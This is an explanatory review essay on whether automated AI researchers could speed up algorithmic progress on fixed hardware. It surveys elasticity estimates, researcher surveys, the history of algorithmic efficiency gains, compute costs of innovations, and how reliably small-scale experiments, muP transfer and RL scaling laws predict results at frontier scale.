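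Other estimates for the wider economy put σ between 0.45 and 0.87, equivalent to the ρ values of −1.2 to −0.15 in the previous section. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a model of labor markets in developing economies, cites a later paper by Oberfield and Raval for an aggregate US value of 0.5 to 0.7, but cautions that this estimate is for traditional capital, not AI.

Davidson's own range for ρ is −0.2 to 0, or a σ between 0.83 and 1. Besides the arguments about the maximum speed and the long run, he points out that factories differ from laboratories. A washing machine company would gain little from unlimited engineers optimizing every step, and it has no equivalent of testing an idea on a model a thousandth of the size. He also notes that manufacturing studies compare larger and smaller numbers of workers, whereas automated researchers might also think faster and better. He cites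 a survey by Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the median one.

With ρ = −0.4 and γ = 0.5, no amount of extra labor could achieve more than about a sixfold gain. Someone who accepts both numbers must believe that a staff of the best current employees would already achieve nearly all the possible gain. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they show that the manufacturing value fits badly with what these researchers believe about their own work.

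Davidson adds that an unlimited number of AI researchers could simulate an experiment by doing the neural network's arithmetic in their heads. Labor can therefore replace compute entirely in principle, and ρ cannot stay below zero forever. He doesn't think this is practical, because the AI researchers would themselves run on chips, and simulating the experiment this way would be far less efficient than running it directly. The argument therefore reveals a flaw in CES, but we can learn little from it about a laboratory with fixed hardware. Allowing for compute bottlenecks, he put the chance of a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year on fixed hardware at 10 to 40 percent.

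### What AI researchers say

In March 2024, interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each colleague and that every copy thought 30 times faster than a human, giving 900 times the cognitive labor. In this scenario, compute would keep growing at its recent pace, with enough extra to run the copies. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports that the employees' estimates of the speedup in AI progress ranged from 2 to 20 times, with a lot of uncertainty.

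Most of them said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. One said there was already a backlog of experiments. They disagreed about the extent to which better thinking could make up for this. One thought that people already choose experiments well and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could choose. Another suspected that a few experiments account for most of the value, so better researchers could run more of the valuable ones. They expected larger gains for small experiments, where writing the code takes most of the time, than for large ones, which researchers have mostly debugged at smaller scales.

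The range of 2 to 20 barely narrows down σ. If γ is 0.5 and the pace of progress rises in proportion to research effort, a 900-fold increase in labor doubles the pace when σ is 0.5 and makes it 20 times faster when σ is about 0.93. These two values of σ span most of the range of economists' estimates. The interviewees were also asked about AI progress in general, part of which comes from buying more chips and would not speed up. Forethought warns that the interviewees came from its authors' professional networks and probably represent researchers who expect fast progress.

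Two other studies provide indirect evidence. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed researchers for Epoch AI, and most of them predicted that AI systems able to solve the existing tests of engineering skill would significantly accelerate AI research. This suggests that engineering labor was scarce too, at least in 2024. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, surveyed AI researchers and found that those who used more compute worried more about lacking it and more often made it their top budget priority. This pattern fits a strict compute limit but would also appear if some kinds of research need more compute than others, so it does not show how easily extra labor could make up for a shortage.

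### The slow corporation

People may find it easier to judge the effect of losing labor than of gaining 900 times as much. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, therefore compare three imaginary companies in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. The companies have the same total compute, equal to one H100 chip running for 10 million years, but different amounts of time and different staff.

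| Company | Time | Staff | Quality of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 1 week | 800 | Nobody above today's median |
| NormalCorp | 1 year | 4,000 | Like a future leading AI company |
| AutomatedCorp | 50 years | 200,000 | All world-class |

AutomatedCorp represents a company with 200,000 AI researchers that are as good as the best humans and work 50 times faster. AutomatedCorp's advantage in running one experiment for many years doesn't count, because the company it represents would have only one calendar year.

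Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's entire output. He argues that if losing that much labor slows research at least tenfold, gaining a similar amount should speed it up at least tenfold. His best guess is a 20-fold speedup. Because more people duplicate more work, he gives AutomatedCorp a 50-fold increase in staff but SlowCorp only a fivefold cut. If the parallelization exponent is 0.7 for the cut and 0.3 for the increase, each changes progress by a factor of about three.

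The argument's weak point is that a large loss from cutting labor doesn't imply a large gain from adding it. If inputs are complements and start in balance, cutting one does more harm than increasing it does good. With ρ = −0.4 and γ = 0.5, a 30-fold cut in labor makes research about nine times slower, while a 30-fold increase makes it only about three times faster. A person could therefore accept the whole argument about SlowCorp and still expect little speedup from AutomatedCorp. Greenblatt and Lifland consider this objection and compare it to growing wheat, where a hundredth of the water ruins the harvest but a hundred times the water hardly helps.

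They doubt that AI research works this way because the field's compute has already grown enormously, and because it would be a strange coincidence if returns to labor fell off right at the human level. The commenter on Davidson's note gave the same two reasons. Davidson replied to the second that human researchers already ask for more compute, and that reply applies here too.

Another asymmetry is that part of SlowCorp's loss has no matching gain for AutomatedCorp. Today's methods suit today's mix of people and chips, and nobody has worked out how to do AI research with far more chips per person, as SlowCorp would need to. AutomatedCorp would face the opposite mismatch, but it would have 50 years of thinking time to adapt, which should reduce the harm.

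Greenblatt considers the speedup at AutomatedCorp the biggest point of disagreement about how much automation would accelerate AI. If it is above 20, he finds it hard to avoid concluding that the first year would bring at least three years' worth of AI progress. But the thought experiment makes people's existing beliefs about labor consistent with each other without adding new information about σ, and those beliefs could be wrong in the same direction.

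### Experiments that could measure it

Ho and Whitfill proposed randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets and counting how many useful improvements each group finds. Random assignment would remove the main difficulty with company records, which is that labor, compute and model size all grew together. They acknowledged that testing whether an improvement works at the largest scale takes as much compute as a frontier training run, an amount only a few companies can afford.

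Whitfill and Wu planned randomized trials to estimate σ. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies randomly vary how much labor and experiment compute each team gets. Because this would be expensive, they offer two cheaper versions. In one, AI labor replaces human labor. In the other, a company asks its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

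The survey's answer about doubling both inputs would give λ, and comparing the other two answers would show which input matters more at present. The survey would be much less useful for estimating σ. With γ = 0.5 and λ = 1, doubling the researchers raises progress by 33 percent if σ is 0.5 and by 47 percent if σ is 2.58. Few managers could tell these apart, although a σ of 0.5 rules out a lasting explosion on a fixed stock of chips and a σ of 2.58 may allow one.

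An experiment would have to change the ratio of labor to compute by a factor of ten or more. Besides being cheaper, AI labor makes such a large change practical, because a company cannot hire ten times as many researchers for one randomly chosen team but can give that team ten times as many tokens. The result would describe current AI systems, which may be much worse than people at choosing experiments, so a low σ could reflect their weaknesses and rise with the next model.

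No company appears to have published the results of such a test. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues still listed surveys and field experiments inside AI companies as future work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a paper on how governments could monitor limits on AI research, also says that the extent to which compute holds back frontier research "is not publicly established".

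## Did past algorithmic progress depend on growing compute?

Compute, staff and algorithmic efficiency all grew together over more than ten years of AI research, so the trends cannot show whether people or compute produced the better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues report that training compute for notable models has risen four- to fivefold a year since 2010, staff at leading companies doubled or tripled each year between 2023 and 2025, and algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year.

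The research equation makes the difficulty plain. Suppose σ is 1, so that research effort is K^γ · L^(1−γ). In steady growth, the growth rate of A is

g_A = r · [γ·g_K + (1−γ)·g_L]

where g_K and g_L are the growth rates of experiment compute and cognitive labor. If both inputs triple every year, the bracket comes to a tripling whatever γ is. Someone who thinks compute does all the work (γ = 1) and someone who thinks labor does (γ = 0) fit the past equally well. They disagree about a future in which labor keeps growing and compute doesn't: the first expects algorithmic progress to die away and the second expects no change. The same difficulty lies behind the opposite values of σ that Whitfill and Wu got from one set of company records.

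If a method saves more compute in a large training run than in a small one, the growth in run size also raises measured algorithmic efficiency, even in a year when nobody invents a new method.

### How fast algorithms improved

The usual figure of about three times a year goes back to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which covers 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and their scores at predicting text from standard collections. Ho and colleagues started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of training data. They assumed that each parameter and each word of data counted for more every year by a constant percentage, and found the percentage that best fit the scores. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given score halved every 8.4 months, a gain of about 2.7 times a year (95 percent confidence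 interval 1.8 to 6.3).

Ho and colleagues attributed to algorithms any improvement that model and data size did not explain, and they assumed that small and large models gain equally from better algorithms. They also tried formulas in which the benefit of scale could vary between architectures or over time. These predicted held-out scores almost as well, so the data could not rule out gains that depend on scale.

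Their figure covers only pre-training. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) also covers later training stages because it starts from what AI agents can do. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures an agent's time horizon: the time a skilled person would need for the software tasks that the agent completes half the time. Time horizons doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes built with the same algorithms to estimate how much of this growth extra compute would explain, and attributed the rest to algorithms. They estimate algorithmic progress at about 3.5 times a year, with a confidence interval from 1.9 to 37.

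Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho, who co-wrote the 2024 study, that algorithmic progress across the whole process of building a model is tenfold a year. This higher figure does not necessarily mean that algorithms improved faster than before, because it covers more kinds of improvement and lies well within Whitfill and colleagues' interval.

### Gains that grow with scale

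All of these estimates treat algorithmic progress as a remainder. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, instead measured how much compute individual known innovations save. They trained a small transformer (3.6 million parameters), the type of neural network behind current language models. In each test they swapped one component for an alternative and compared how much compute the two versions needed to reach the same prediction error.

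The tests covered five parts of how a model is built and trained. Moving the normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a stable range, from after each block to before it raised efficiency the most, by a factor of 1.87. AdamW, the usual rule for updating a model's weights, was 1.67 times as efficient as the older method, plain gradient descent. A newer way of encoding word positions raised efficiency by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function by 1.17. The choice of learning-rate schedule made less than 5 percent difference.

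These gains do not multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues put older versions of four components back at the same time, the network became only 1.33 times less efficient, compared with the 3.55 times expected from multiplying the separate results. They compare replacing one component at a time to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would probably run worse than it did in a Model T.

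Gundlach and colleagues also compared the modern transformer with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a standard language architecture before the transformer appeared in 2017. At this small scale, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient. Combining this with other studies' estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into pieces, and mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of their weights for each word) gives a total efficiency gain of about 76 times, or 1.5 times a year from 2012 to 2023. The total gain they take from Ho's study is 22,000 times.

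To look for the missing factor of 290, Gundlach and colleagues trained both architectures at many sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the transformer and 20.5 million for the LSTM. A tenfold increase in compute cut the transformer's avoidable error by 19 percent and the LSTM's by 14 percent. Because this difference compounds, the transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold at a stricter error threshold, and the fitted lines imply that it nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. A transformer with 2017-style components improved with scale almost as fast as the modern one, so the later refinements seem to save about the same fraction of compute at any size.

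Gundlach and colleagues then extended the lines to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a notable model's training compute in 2023. At that scale, the switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data adds a factor of 3.7. The rule that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 put too little into data, and the Chinchilla study corrected it in 2022. Gundlach and colleagues assume that developers followed each rule in turn, and they calculate that the efficiency lost to the mistake grows at large scales. All other changes together add a factor of 2.6. The combined gain is a factor of 3,360, or 2.1 times a year, and the two changes that depend on scale make up 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale.

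The direction of this result is much more certain than its size. The experiments reached roughly 10¹⁷ operations, so the figure of 352 comes from extending a fitted line about five orders of magnitude further. If the difference between the two slopes were a quarter smaller or larger than measured, the total would be 485 or 35,860. Few researchers have studied how LSTMs scale, and better settings might narrow their gap with transformers. At smaller sizes, the line agrees reasonably well with other work. It gives the transformer a 77-fold advantage at 2017 compute levels, compared with 60-fold from Ho and colleagues and 20- to 50-fold from another group. Gundlach and colleagues also cite Parker Whitfill's argument that the 22,000 may be about ten times too high because compute and measured efficiency rose together, and a total of 2,200 would be close to their own.

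If they are right, much of what looks like a stream of inventions is one invention whose benefit grew each year because compute was growing. They give the example of a series of mixture-of-experts models trained with the same methods and ever more compute. The series' algorithmic efficiency grows 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but doesn't grow at all when measured against ordinary transformers. A laboratory on fixed hardware would get none of the 63 percent, because it comes only from the growth in compute.

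### What the innovations cost to find

Progress can also depend on compute because finding a method takes a lot of it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. They range from the transformer to techniques for splitting a training run across many chips. For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations used to train every model in the original paper, including ablations, and recorded the speed of the hardware where the paper gave enough detail.

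Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no operations. Most of these nine are faster ways to compute the same result, so a short test is enough, though some of the tests needed hundreds of chips. For the other 27, the compute behind an innovation grew 2.5 times a year, with a confidence interval of 1.9 to 3.4. Chips became only about 1.3 times cheaper a year for the same work, so researchers were spending more on each innovation.

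Even so, growth of 2.5 times a year is slower than the four- to fivefold annual growth of training compute. Going by the original papers, developing an innovation took a shrinking fraction of the compute used for a frontier training run. This counts against the assumption behind Whitfill and Wu's near-frontier estimate that useful experiments must grow in step with the largest runs.

Barnett then asked which innovations would have been possible under a limit on compute. A cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2 would have allowed about half of them. So would a cap of eight H100 chips, although the hardware is known for only 23 of the 36 innovations. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, but sorting the catalog by date casts some doubt on this. The table uses a cap of 10²¹ operations, which would also have allowed exactly half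 of the innovations.

| Published | Innovations | Possible under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2022 | 15 | 12 |
| 2022–2023 | 13 | 6 |
| 2024 | 8 | 0 |

The drop doesn't prove that newer ideas need so much compute. Five of the eight innovations from 2024 are DeepSeek's own, and a company with a large cluster will use it whether or not an idea requires it. Barnett notes that researchers under a cap would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner. On the other hand, the catalog leaves out failed attempts, most of the later work that checked the methods at full scale, and all unpublished work from closed laboratories. OpenAI used nine-tenths of its R&D compute outside final training runs, which suggests that these omissions are large.

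Barnett also counts every innovation equally and leaves the question of their value to future work. Gundlach's estimates partly answer that question. They attribute 72 percent of the gains up to 2023, on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and 16 percent to the Chinchilla rule. The transformer's inventors developed it with about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine with eight chips, while the Chinchilla rule took about 10²³ operations, or 2,600 times as many. A tight cap on compute would have allowed the transformer's development but blocked the Chinchilla study, at least in the form it took.

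So the most valuable idea in the record took little compute to find and to recognize, and needed scale only to give its full benefit. It clearly beat the LSTM even in Gundlach's experiments, which took three days on eight older chips. But Gundlach and colleagues point out that some methods might do worse than existing ones in small tests and better in large ones. Researchers without enough compute for the large test would have dropped such a method, so neither study would include it.

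### Two readings of the same history

Cunningham and colleagues put the case that algorithms need scale into a deliberately extreme model:

C = min(A, T) · T

Better algorithms help only as far as there is compute to make use of them. In the conventional model, they always help: C = A · T, where C is the resulting capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute.

Suppose A and T are both 100, so C is 10,000 in either model. If automated researchers raise A to 1,000 on the same chips, C rises to 100,000 in the conventional model but stays at 10,000 in the extreme one. If T then also rises to 1,000, C is 1 million in both. The two models can't be distinguished while algorithms and compute grow in step, because they give the same C. Analysts usually estimate algorithmic progress by dividing C by T. In the extreme model, once A is ahead of T, that division gives T, so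 they would count the growth of compute twice, once as compute and once as algorithmic progress. A software intelligence explosion would stall in the extreme model as soon as A overtook T, with C stuck at T².

Cunningham and colleagues also offer a different explanation, which economists call directed technical change. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scales because scale was growing, which made those algorithms more useful to find. If compute had been scarce, they would have had little reason to look for such algorithms and no way to test them. In a lasting shortage, they might instead look for methods that get more and more out of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Barnett expects a similar shift under compute caps. If this explanation is right, rapid progress on fixed hardware is still possible, and past progress at small scale is a poor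 guide to how fast it could be because few people were working on it.

The best place to look for a difference is a small, fixed target that people have worked on deliberately, such as GPT-2. Efficiency in matching GPT-2 has improved about 2.5 times a year, close to the usual estimates for progress at the frontier. At small scale, Gundlach's experiments and the estimates added from other studies together give only 1.5 times a year. About two-fifths of that, on a logarithmic scale, comes from the switch to the transformer, which GPT-2 already used. This seems to support directed search, but the comparison is loose. Cunningham and colleagues define the GPT-2 measure by training time, so the gain may include software that keeps chips busier, and their measure runs three years beyond Gundlach's period. Some of the methods may also have come from work at larger scales.

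METR's tests of AI agents on a related task, speeding up the training of a small GPT-2-style model, are less encouraging. The agents found speedups cheaply at first, but their progress roughly flattened once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Returns on human labor fell much more slowly. Current agents may run out of easy improvements, in which case a better agent would get further, or such a small task may have little room left for improvement.

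Testing each new method at several sizes would show directly whether its gains depend on scale. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies for efficiency estimates of this kind, and for the training compute of models released since 2024, which outsiders can only guess. The most useful evidence would come from a long test of methods that researchers developed for small runs, since Gundlach's experiments can only show how methods from a period of growing compute perform at smaller scale.

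It would also be informative if labor and compute stopped growing together, and that may have begun. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If labor was holding research back, algorithmic efficiency should now rise faster than growth in experiment compute can explain, whereas if compute was the limit, the extra labor should mostly lengthen the queue of experiments. Only the companies have the figures needed to check which is happening.

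### What slower compute growth would do to forecasts

Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute limits research and work out what happens if its growth slows. Experiment compute is the only input in their research equation, so in steady growth algorithmic efficiency grows r times as fast as experiment compute. An agent's time horizon depends on effective compute. If experiment and training compute each keep a constant share of the total, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of R&D compute, so halving the growth rate of R&D compute halves the horizon's growth rate. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this setup rules out a software intelligence explosion.

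The result depends on the time horizon following a power law in effective compute. Evidence for this comes from two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which the training method stayed much the same while compute varied over about four orders of magnitude. A single slope explained 91 percent of the variation within the families, or 95 percent after a correction for models trained on too little data for their size. This supports the power law but has no bearing on whether labor could replace compute in research, because the larger models in a family did not come from further research.

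Whitfill and colleagues estimated future compute from OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, as reported in the press in September 2025, in which growth slows from about 2028. They project that agents will reach a one-month time horizon in 2033, four years later than under the old trend. If agents must succeed 80 percent of the time rather than half the time, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them happens during the slowdown. These dates assume a seven-month doubling time, and a faster trend would make them earlier.

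The fit also leveled off slightly for the largest models. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven.

They also tried adding human researchers to the equation, with σ equal to 1 and OpenAI's staff growing 1.6 times a year. Halving the growth of compute then slows the time horizon's growth by about 45 percent, where the compute-only version gives 50. (They place a weight of two-thirds on labor and cite Ho and Whitfill, who had estimated that figure for compute, but swapping the weights changes the answer by only a few points.)

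The answer is so close to the original because human staff grow slowly. In the same equation, R&D compute grows about 3.3-fold a year. To offset a halving of that growth, labor would have to grow about 5.5-fold a year if labor's weight is two-thirds, and about 34-fold if it is one-third. No company can hire that fast, but research inference at OpenAI has recently been doubling roughly every month, a rate of about 4,000-fold a year. That pace couldn't last long on a limited stock of chips, and σ may be below 1, in which case labor growth would help less and less. But even a few months of it would take the forecast outside the conditions under which time horizons and compute grew together.

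## How much can small experiments tell about large models?

A laboratory without enough compute to test every idea at full size can test ideas on small models and predict how they would work on large ones. The better these predictions are, the more research it can do with the same chips. In the near-frontier form of the research equation, this gain is x, which is 1,000 if tests at a thousandth of frontier scale are informative.

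### How a proxy experiment works

A single small run is a poor guide, because a method's advantage can change with scale. Researchers therefore train a ladder of models, each with perhaps ten times the compute of the one before, and draw a curve through the results. The curve usually follows a scaling law:

avoidable error = a · C^(−b)

Here C is training compute, a is the error at one unit of compute, and b sets how fast the error falls as compute grows. A model's total error also includes a floor that no amount of compute removes, which researchers must estimate too. The law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, so researchers can predict the result of a larger run by extending the line.

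In a hypothetical example, a laboratory compares an old method (a = 1.00, b = 0.10) with a new one (a = 1.20, b = 0.12). A frontier run takes 100,000 units of compute, 1,000 times as much as the largest test.

| Compute | Error, old method | Error, new method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.200 |
| 10 | 0.794 | 0.910 |
| 100 | 0.631 | 0.691 |
| 100,000 (not run) | 0.316 | 0.301 |

The old method has lower error at every size the laboratory tests, so anyone who judged by the run at 100 units would keep it. But the ladder shows that the new method's error falls 24 percent with each tenfold increase in compute, while the old method's falls 21 percent. On these trends, the two errors are equal at about 9,100 units, and at the frontier the old method would need 1.6 times the compute to match the new one. A ladder uses 111 units per method instead of 100, so x drops only from 1,000 to about 900.

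Noise is a bigger problem than the amount of compute the experiments use. Suppose the new method's error at 100 units is measured 3 percent too high, at 0.711. The line through the three points then predicts 0.323 at the frontier, and the lab drops the better method. The mistake grows from 3 percent to 7 percent because the line extends three orders of magnitude past the last measurement. Repeating the runs would average out the noise but use more compute, and it would not help if the true curve bends beyond 100 units. The ratio of sizes is therefore the most that x can be.

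Gundlach and colleagues found that LSTMs and transformers differ in slope. Scaling laws have also misled people, as the 2020 rule did before the Chinchilla study corrected it. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) point out that neither the 2020 study nor the Chinchilla study checked its predictions on runs larger than the ones it had fitted. They credit DeepSeek with doing so in 2024. Whitfill and Wu mention that algorithms that suit a model like GPT-2 might be bad for one like GPT-4. They could have modeled this as a loss of algorithmic quality when training runs grow, but they left it out.

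### Carrying settings from a small model to a large one

A good method can also underperform at large scale because nobody has tuned it there. The most important setting is usually the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's weights. The best learning rate for a small model is often wrong for a large one, and searching for the right one on the large model would take many full-size runs.

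Greg Yang and Edward Hu proposed a solution in 2021, the maximal update parametrization (μP), a set of rules for adjusting each layer as a network gets wider so that the same base learning rate stays close to the best one. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) explains the reasoning for networks trained with AdamW. In a hidden layer, each unit adds up signals from n others, where n is the width. If every weight moves by the same amount, the sum changes n times as much, so the learning rate has to shrink in proportion to 1/n. The embedding layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers, looks up one row per token and doesn't sum across the width, so its learning rate can stay the same.

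The standard setup gives all layers one learning rate. If a model goes from a width of 256 to 8,192, the hidden layers need a rate 32 times lower, and the embedding layer gets the same cut for no good reason. μP cuts the rate for the hidden layers and the last layer but leaves the embedding layer's rate alone. It also starts the last layer with smaller random weights, keeps the learning rate of the normalization layers constant, and scales down the attention scores more strongly. (Attention is the part of a transformer that decides which earlier tokens matter for the next one.)

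Tuning a large model this way takes three steps:

1. Build a narrow version of the large model that follows the μP rules.
2. Search for the best settings on the narrow version, where each run is cheap.
3. Give the large model the same base settings and let the rules convert them layer by layer.

*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) gives a formula for the conversion, in which the best setting for the large model equals the best setting for the small one multiplied by the ratio of the large model's default setting to the small one's. μP is a way of choosing good defaults. If the defaults are badly chosen, the large model may do no better than the small one.

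Yang and colleagues tested the procedure in *Tensor Programs V* (2022). They tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used the same settings for a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion, about 170 times as many. The resulting model beat the published scores for that version, and the tuning used 7 percent as much compute as the pretraining run.

Why μP works so well is less clear. Kalra and Barkeshli note that the theory assumes a fixed amount of data and a limited number of training steps as width grows without bound, whereas developers increase data along with model size and train for many steps. They tested all 16 combinations of the four changes that separate μP from the standard setup, and almost all of the benefit came from the embedding layer's learning rate. Raising that rate alone in the standard setup smoothed out training and made the settings carry over about as well as under μP.

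They also measured whether a small mistake in the learning rate does more or less harm as the model grows. In one μP test the harm shrank with width, as a laboratory extrapolating from small models would want. But weight decay, a common technique that keeps weights from growing too large, made the extrapolation less robust when data grew in step with the number of parameters, as it usually does in pretraining.

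In the largest recent comparison, μP did worse than a formula fitted to smaller training runs. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, trained mixture-of-experts models with 550 million, 1 billion, 2 billion and 3 billion parameters, using seven learning rates and about 120 billion tokens of data. They used these runs to derive a formula for the best learning rate, which falls by about 14 percent when the model doubles in size and about 22 percent when the data doubles. They then trained models of 4 billion and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, once with the formula's learning rate and once with settings tuned on a 2-billion-parameter model and carried over with μP.

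The formula performed better at both sizes. After a final training phase on better data, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 1.3 points higher on a broad knowledge test in English and 2.2 points higher on one in Chinese. Zhou and colleagues also tuned separate learning rates for the embedding layer and three other parts of the model, but found no significant gain. This seems to conflict with Kalra and Barkeshli's result. The two groups used different kinds of models, and some recent design changes may already provide part of the benefit that μP was meant to provide.

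The ladder that produced the formula took about nine-tenths as much compute as the 12-billion-parameter run, measured as parameters times tokens and assuming every model size was trained at all seven learning rates. A ladder like this saves compute only if its formula holds for much larger models or many later runs. Zhou and colleagues did not have the compute to test how far it holds.

*Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (Ghosh, Wu and Bietti, 2025) gives a condition under which tuning on small models uses compute more efficiently than tuning the large model directly. As models grow, the loss from using slightly wrong settings has to shrink faster than the performance gap between a finite model and an infinitely large one. The paper also constructs artificial problems where this condition fails even under μP. Efficient transfer therefore depends on the structure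 of the problem, and μP alone does not guarantee it.

Some training settings don't carry over from small networks to large ones. *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026), a study of neural networks for particle physics, used μP to transfer the learning rate to larger networks but found that the same approach generally fails for regularization, the settings that keep a network from memorizing its data. New kinds of networks can also need new scaling rules. *Maximal Update Parametrization and Zero-Shot Hyperparameter Transfer for Fourier Neural Operators* (2025) had to derive the rules again for a type of network whose cost comes mainly from something other than width.

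Even where the transfer works, it finds good settings for a given method but doesn't determine which of two methods is better. It does make comparisons between methods fairer, since neither does worse for lack of tuning.

### Reproducing large-scale problems in small models

Some failures seem to appear only in large runs. Training that is stable at small scale can become unstable at a larger scale with the same settings, and most researchers cannot afford to study the cause at full size.

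*Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman et al., 2023) showed that small models trained at higher learning rates can reproduce two training instabilities seen in large models, one in the attention scores and one in the model's output scores. The remedies that developers had used in large models also worked in the small ones. A laboratory can therefore test a remedy with little compute if it already knows which problem to look for.

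Zhou and colleagues used a related approach to explain their results. The theory behind μP predicts that, under the standard setup, some quantities inside the network will grow without limit as the model gets wider. This did not happen in their models. When they removed QK-Norm, which normalizes the inputs to the attention scores, the scores began to grow with width. They conclude that newer designs have made training less sensitive to its settings, which would make small tests of those settings more reliable.

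They also found that the quantities they tracked changed more when they added training data than when they made the model larger. A test that shrinks the model and cuts training short could therefore miss a problem that a longer run on the same small model would reveal. This limits how much compute such a test can save.

### Reinforcement learning and post-training

Most scaling laws describe pretraining, where the training data is fixed. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that earn a reward. The data changes as the model improves, and rewards can jump or stall, so there is less reason to expect a smooth curve. RL also takes a growing share of compute, so the lack of good small-scale proxies matters more.

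Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, did much of their work at Meta and used more than 400,000 chip-hours. They found that the success rate on mathematics problems follows an S-shaped curve:

gain = maximum gain / (1 + (C_mid / C)^s)

Here C is RL compute, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and s is the steepness. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run on a model with 8 billion parameters closely predicted the rest of the run, which continued to 100,000 chip-hours. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, a curve fitted to 16,000 chip-hours matched the results up to about 45,000.

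These predictions are for the same model trained two or three times as long. Khatri and colleagues leave laws that cover different model sizes to future work. Most of their comparisons of methods used runs of up to 16,000 chip-hours, and their longest run used about 100,000, so x is about 6, far from 1,000. Even then, the comparison relies on the ranking at 16,000 chip-hours still holding at 100,000.

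Their experiments include several choices that looked good in short runs and did worse in long ones:

- Smaller batches of training examples did better early, but larger batches overtook them as compute grew. In some small-batch runs, scores on outside tests stopped improving while scores on the laboratory's own validation problems kept rising, so the usual measure of progress hid the failure.
- Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens per answer instead of 14,000 slowed progress at first and led to better results later.
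- Some design choices became unstable beyond about 4,000 chip-hours, so the first round of comparisons had to stop there.

A laboratory that tests only on a smaller model may also drop a useful change. Khatri and colleagues found that computing the model's last layer with higher numerical precision made little difference to their final method on the 8-billion-parameter model but clearly improved the results on the larger model.

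*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) reports a similar case for AI agents. When the reward depended only on whether the agent succeeded, a model with 1.5 billion parameters showed no clear improvement early in training, while one with 7 billion learned quickly. Someone who tested that reward only briefly on the small model would probably have rejected it.

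The shape of the curve is also uncertain. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives two common formulas from a simplified model of RL training. One is an S-shaped curve, which levels off, and the other is a straight line against the logarithm of compute, which does not. Both match the model closely over a limited range. A good fit to a short run is therefore weak evidence about whether a method will level off, which a laboratory needs to know when choosing between methods for a much longer run.

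Zheng and colleagues extrapolated much further, but for agents that play two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. They fitted laws for the best settings, the best model size and the final score. Predictions based on ordinary game scores were poor, so they used Elo ratings, which rank agents by how often each one beats another's score on the same set of game levels. The laws, fitted on training runs of up to 10¹⁷ operations, were nearly right at ten times that compute. At 100 times, both agents scored about 80 Elo points below the prediction, which changes the expected win rate by about 11 percentage points. Even so, the Craftax agent reached 54.0 percent of the maximum score, against 20.6 percent for the best earlier published result.

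Craftax also showed why a small test can pick the wrong model. The larger of two models was ahead at 10¹⁴ operations, behind at 3 × 10¹⁴ and ahead again at 10¹⁵. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the agents were switching from fighting enemies to entering a dungeon, which earns more reward. Replacing one skill with another needs no extra capacity, so the smaller model gained from the additional practice it got for the same compute. They argue against expecting scaling laws to hold in every RL environment. A scaling ladder with all its runs in the range where the smaller model was ahead would have given the wrong answer about model size.

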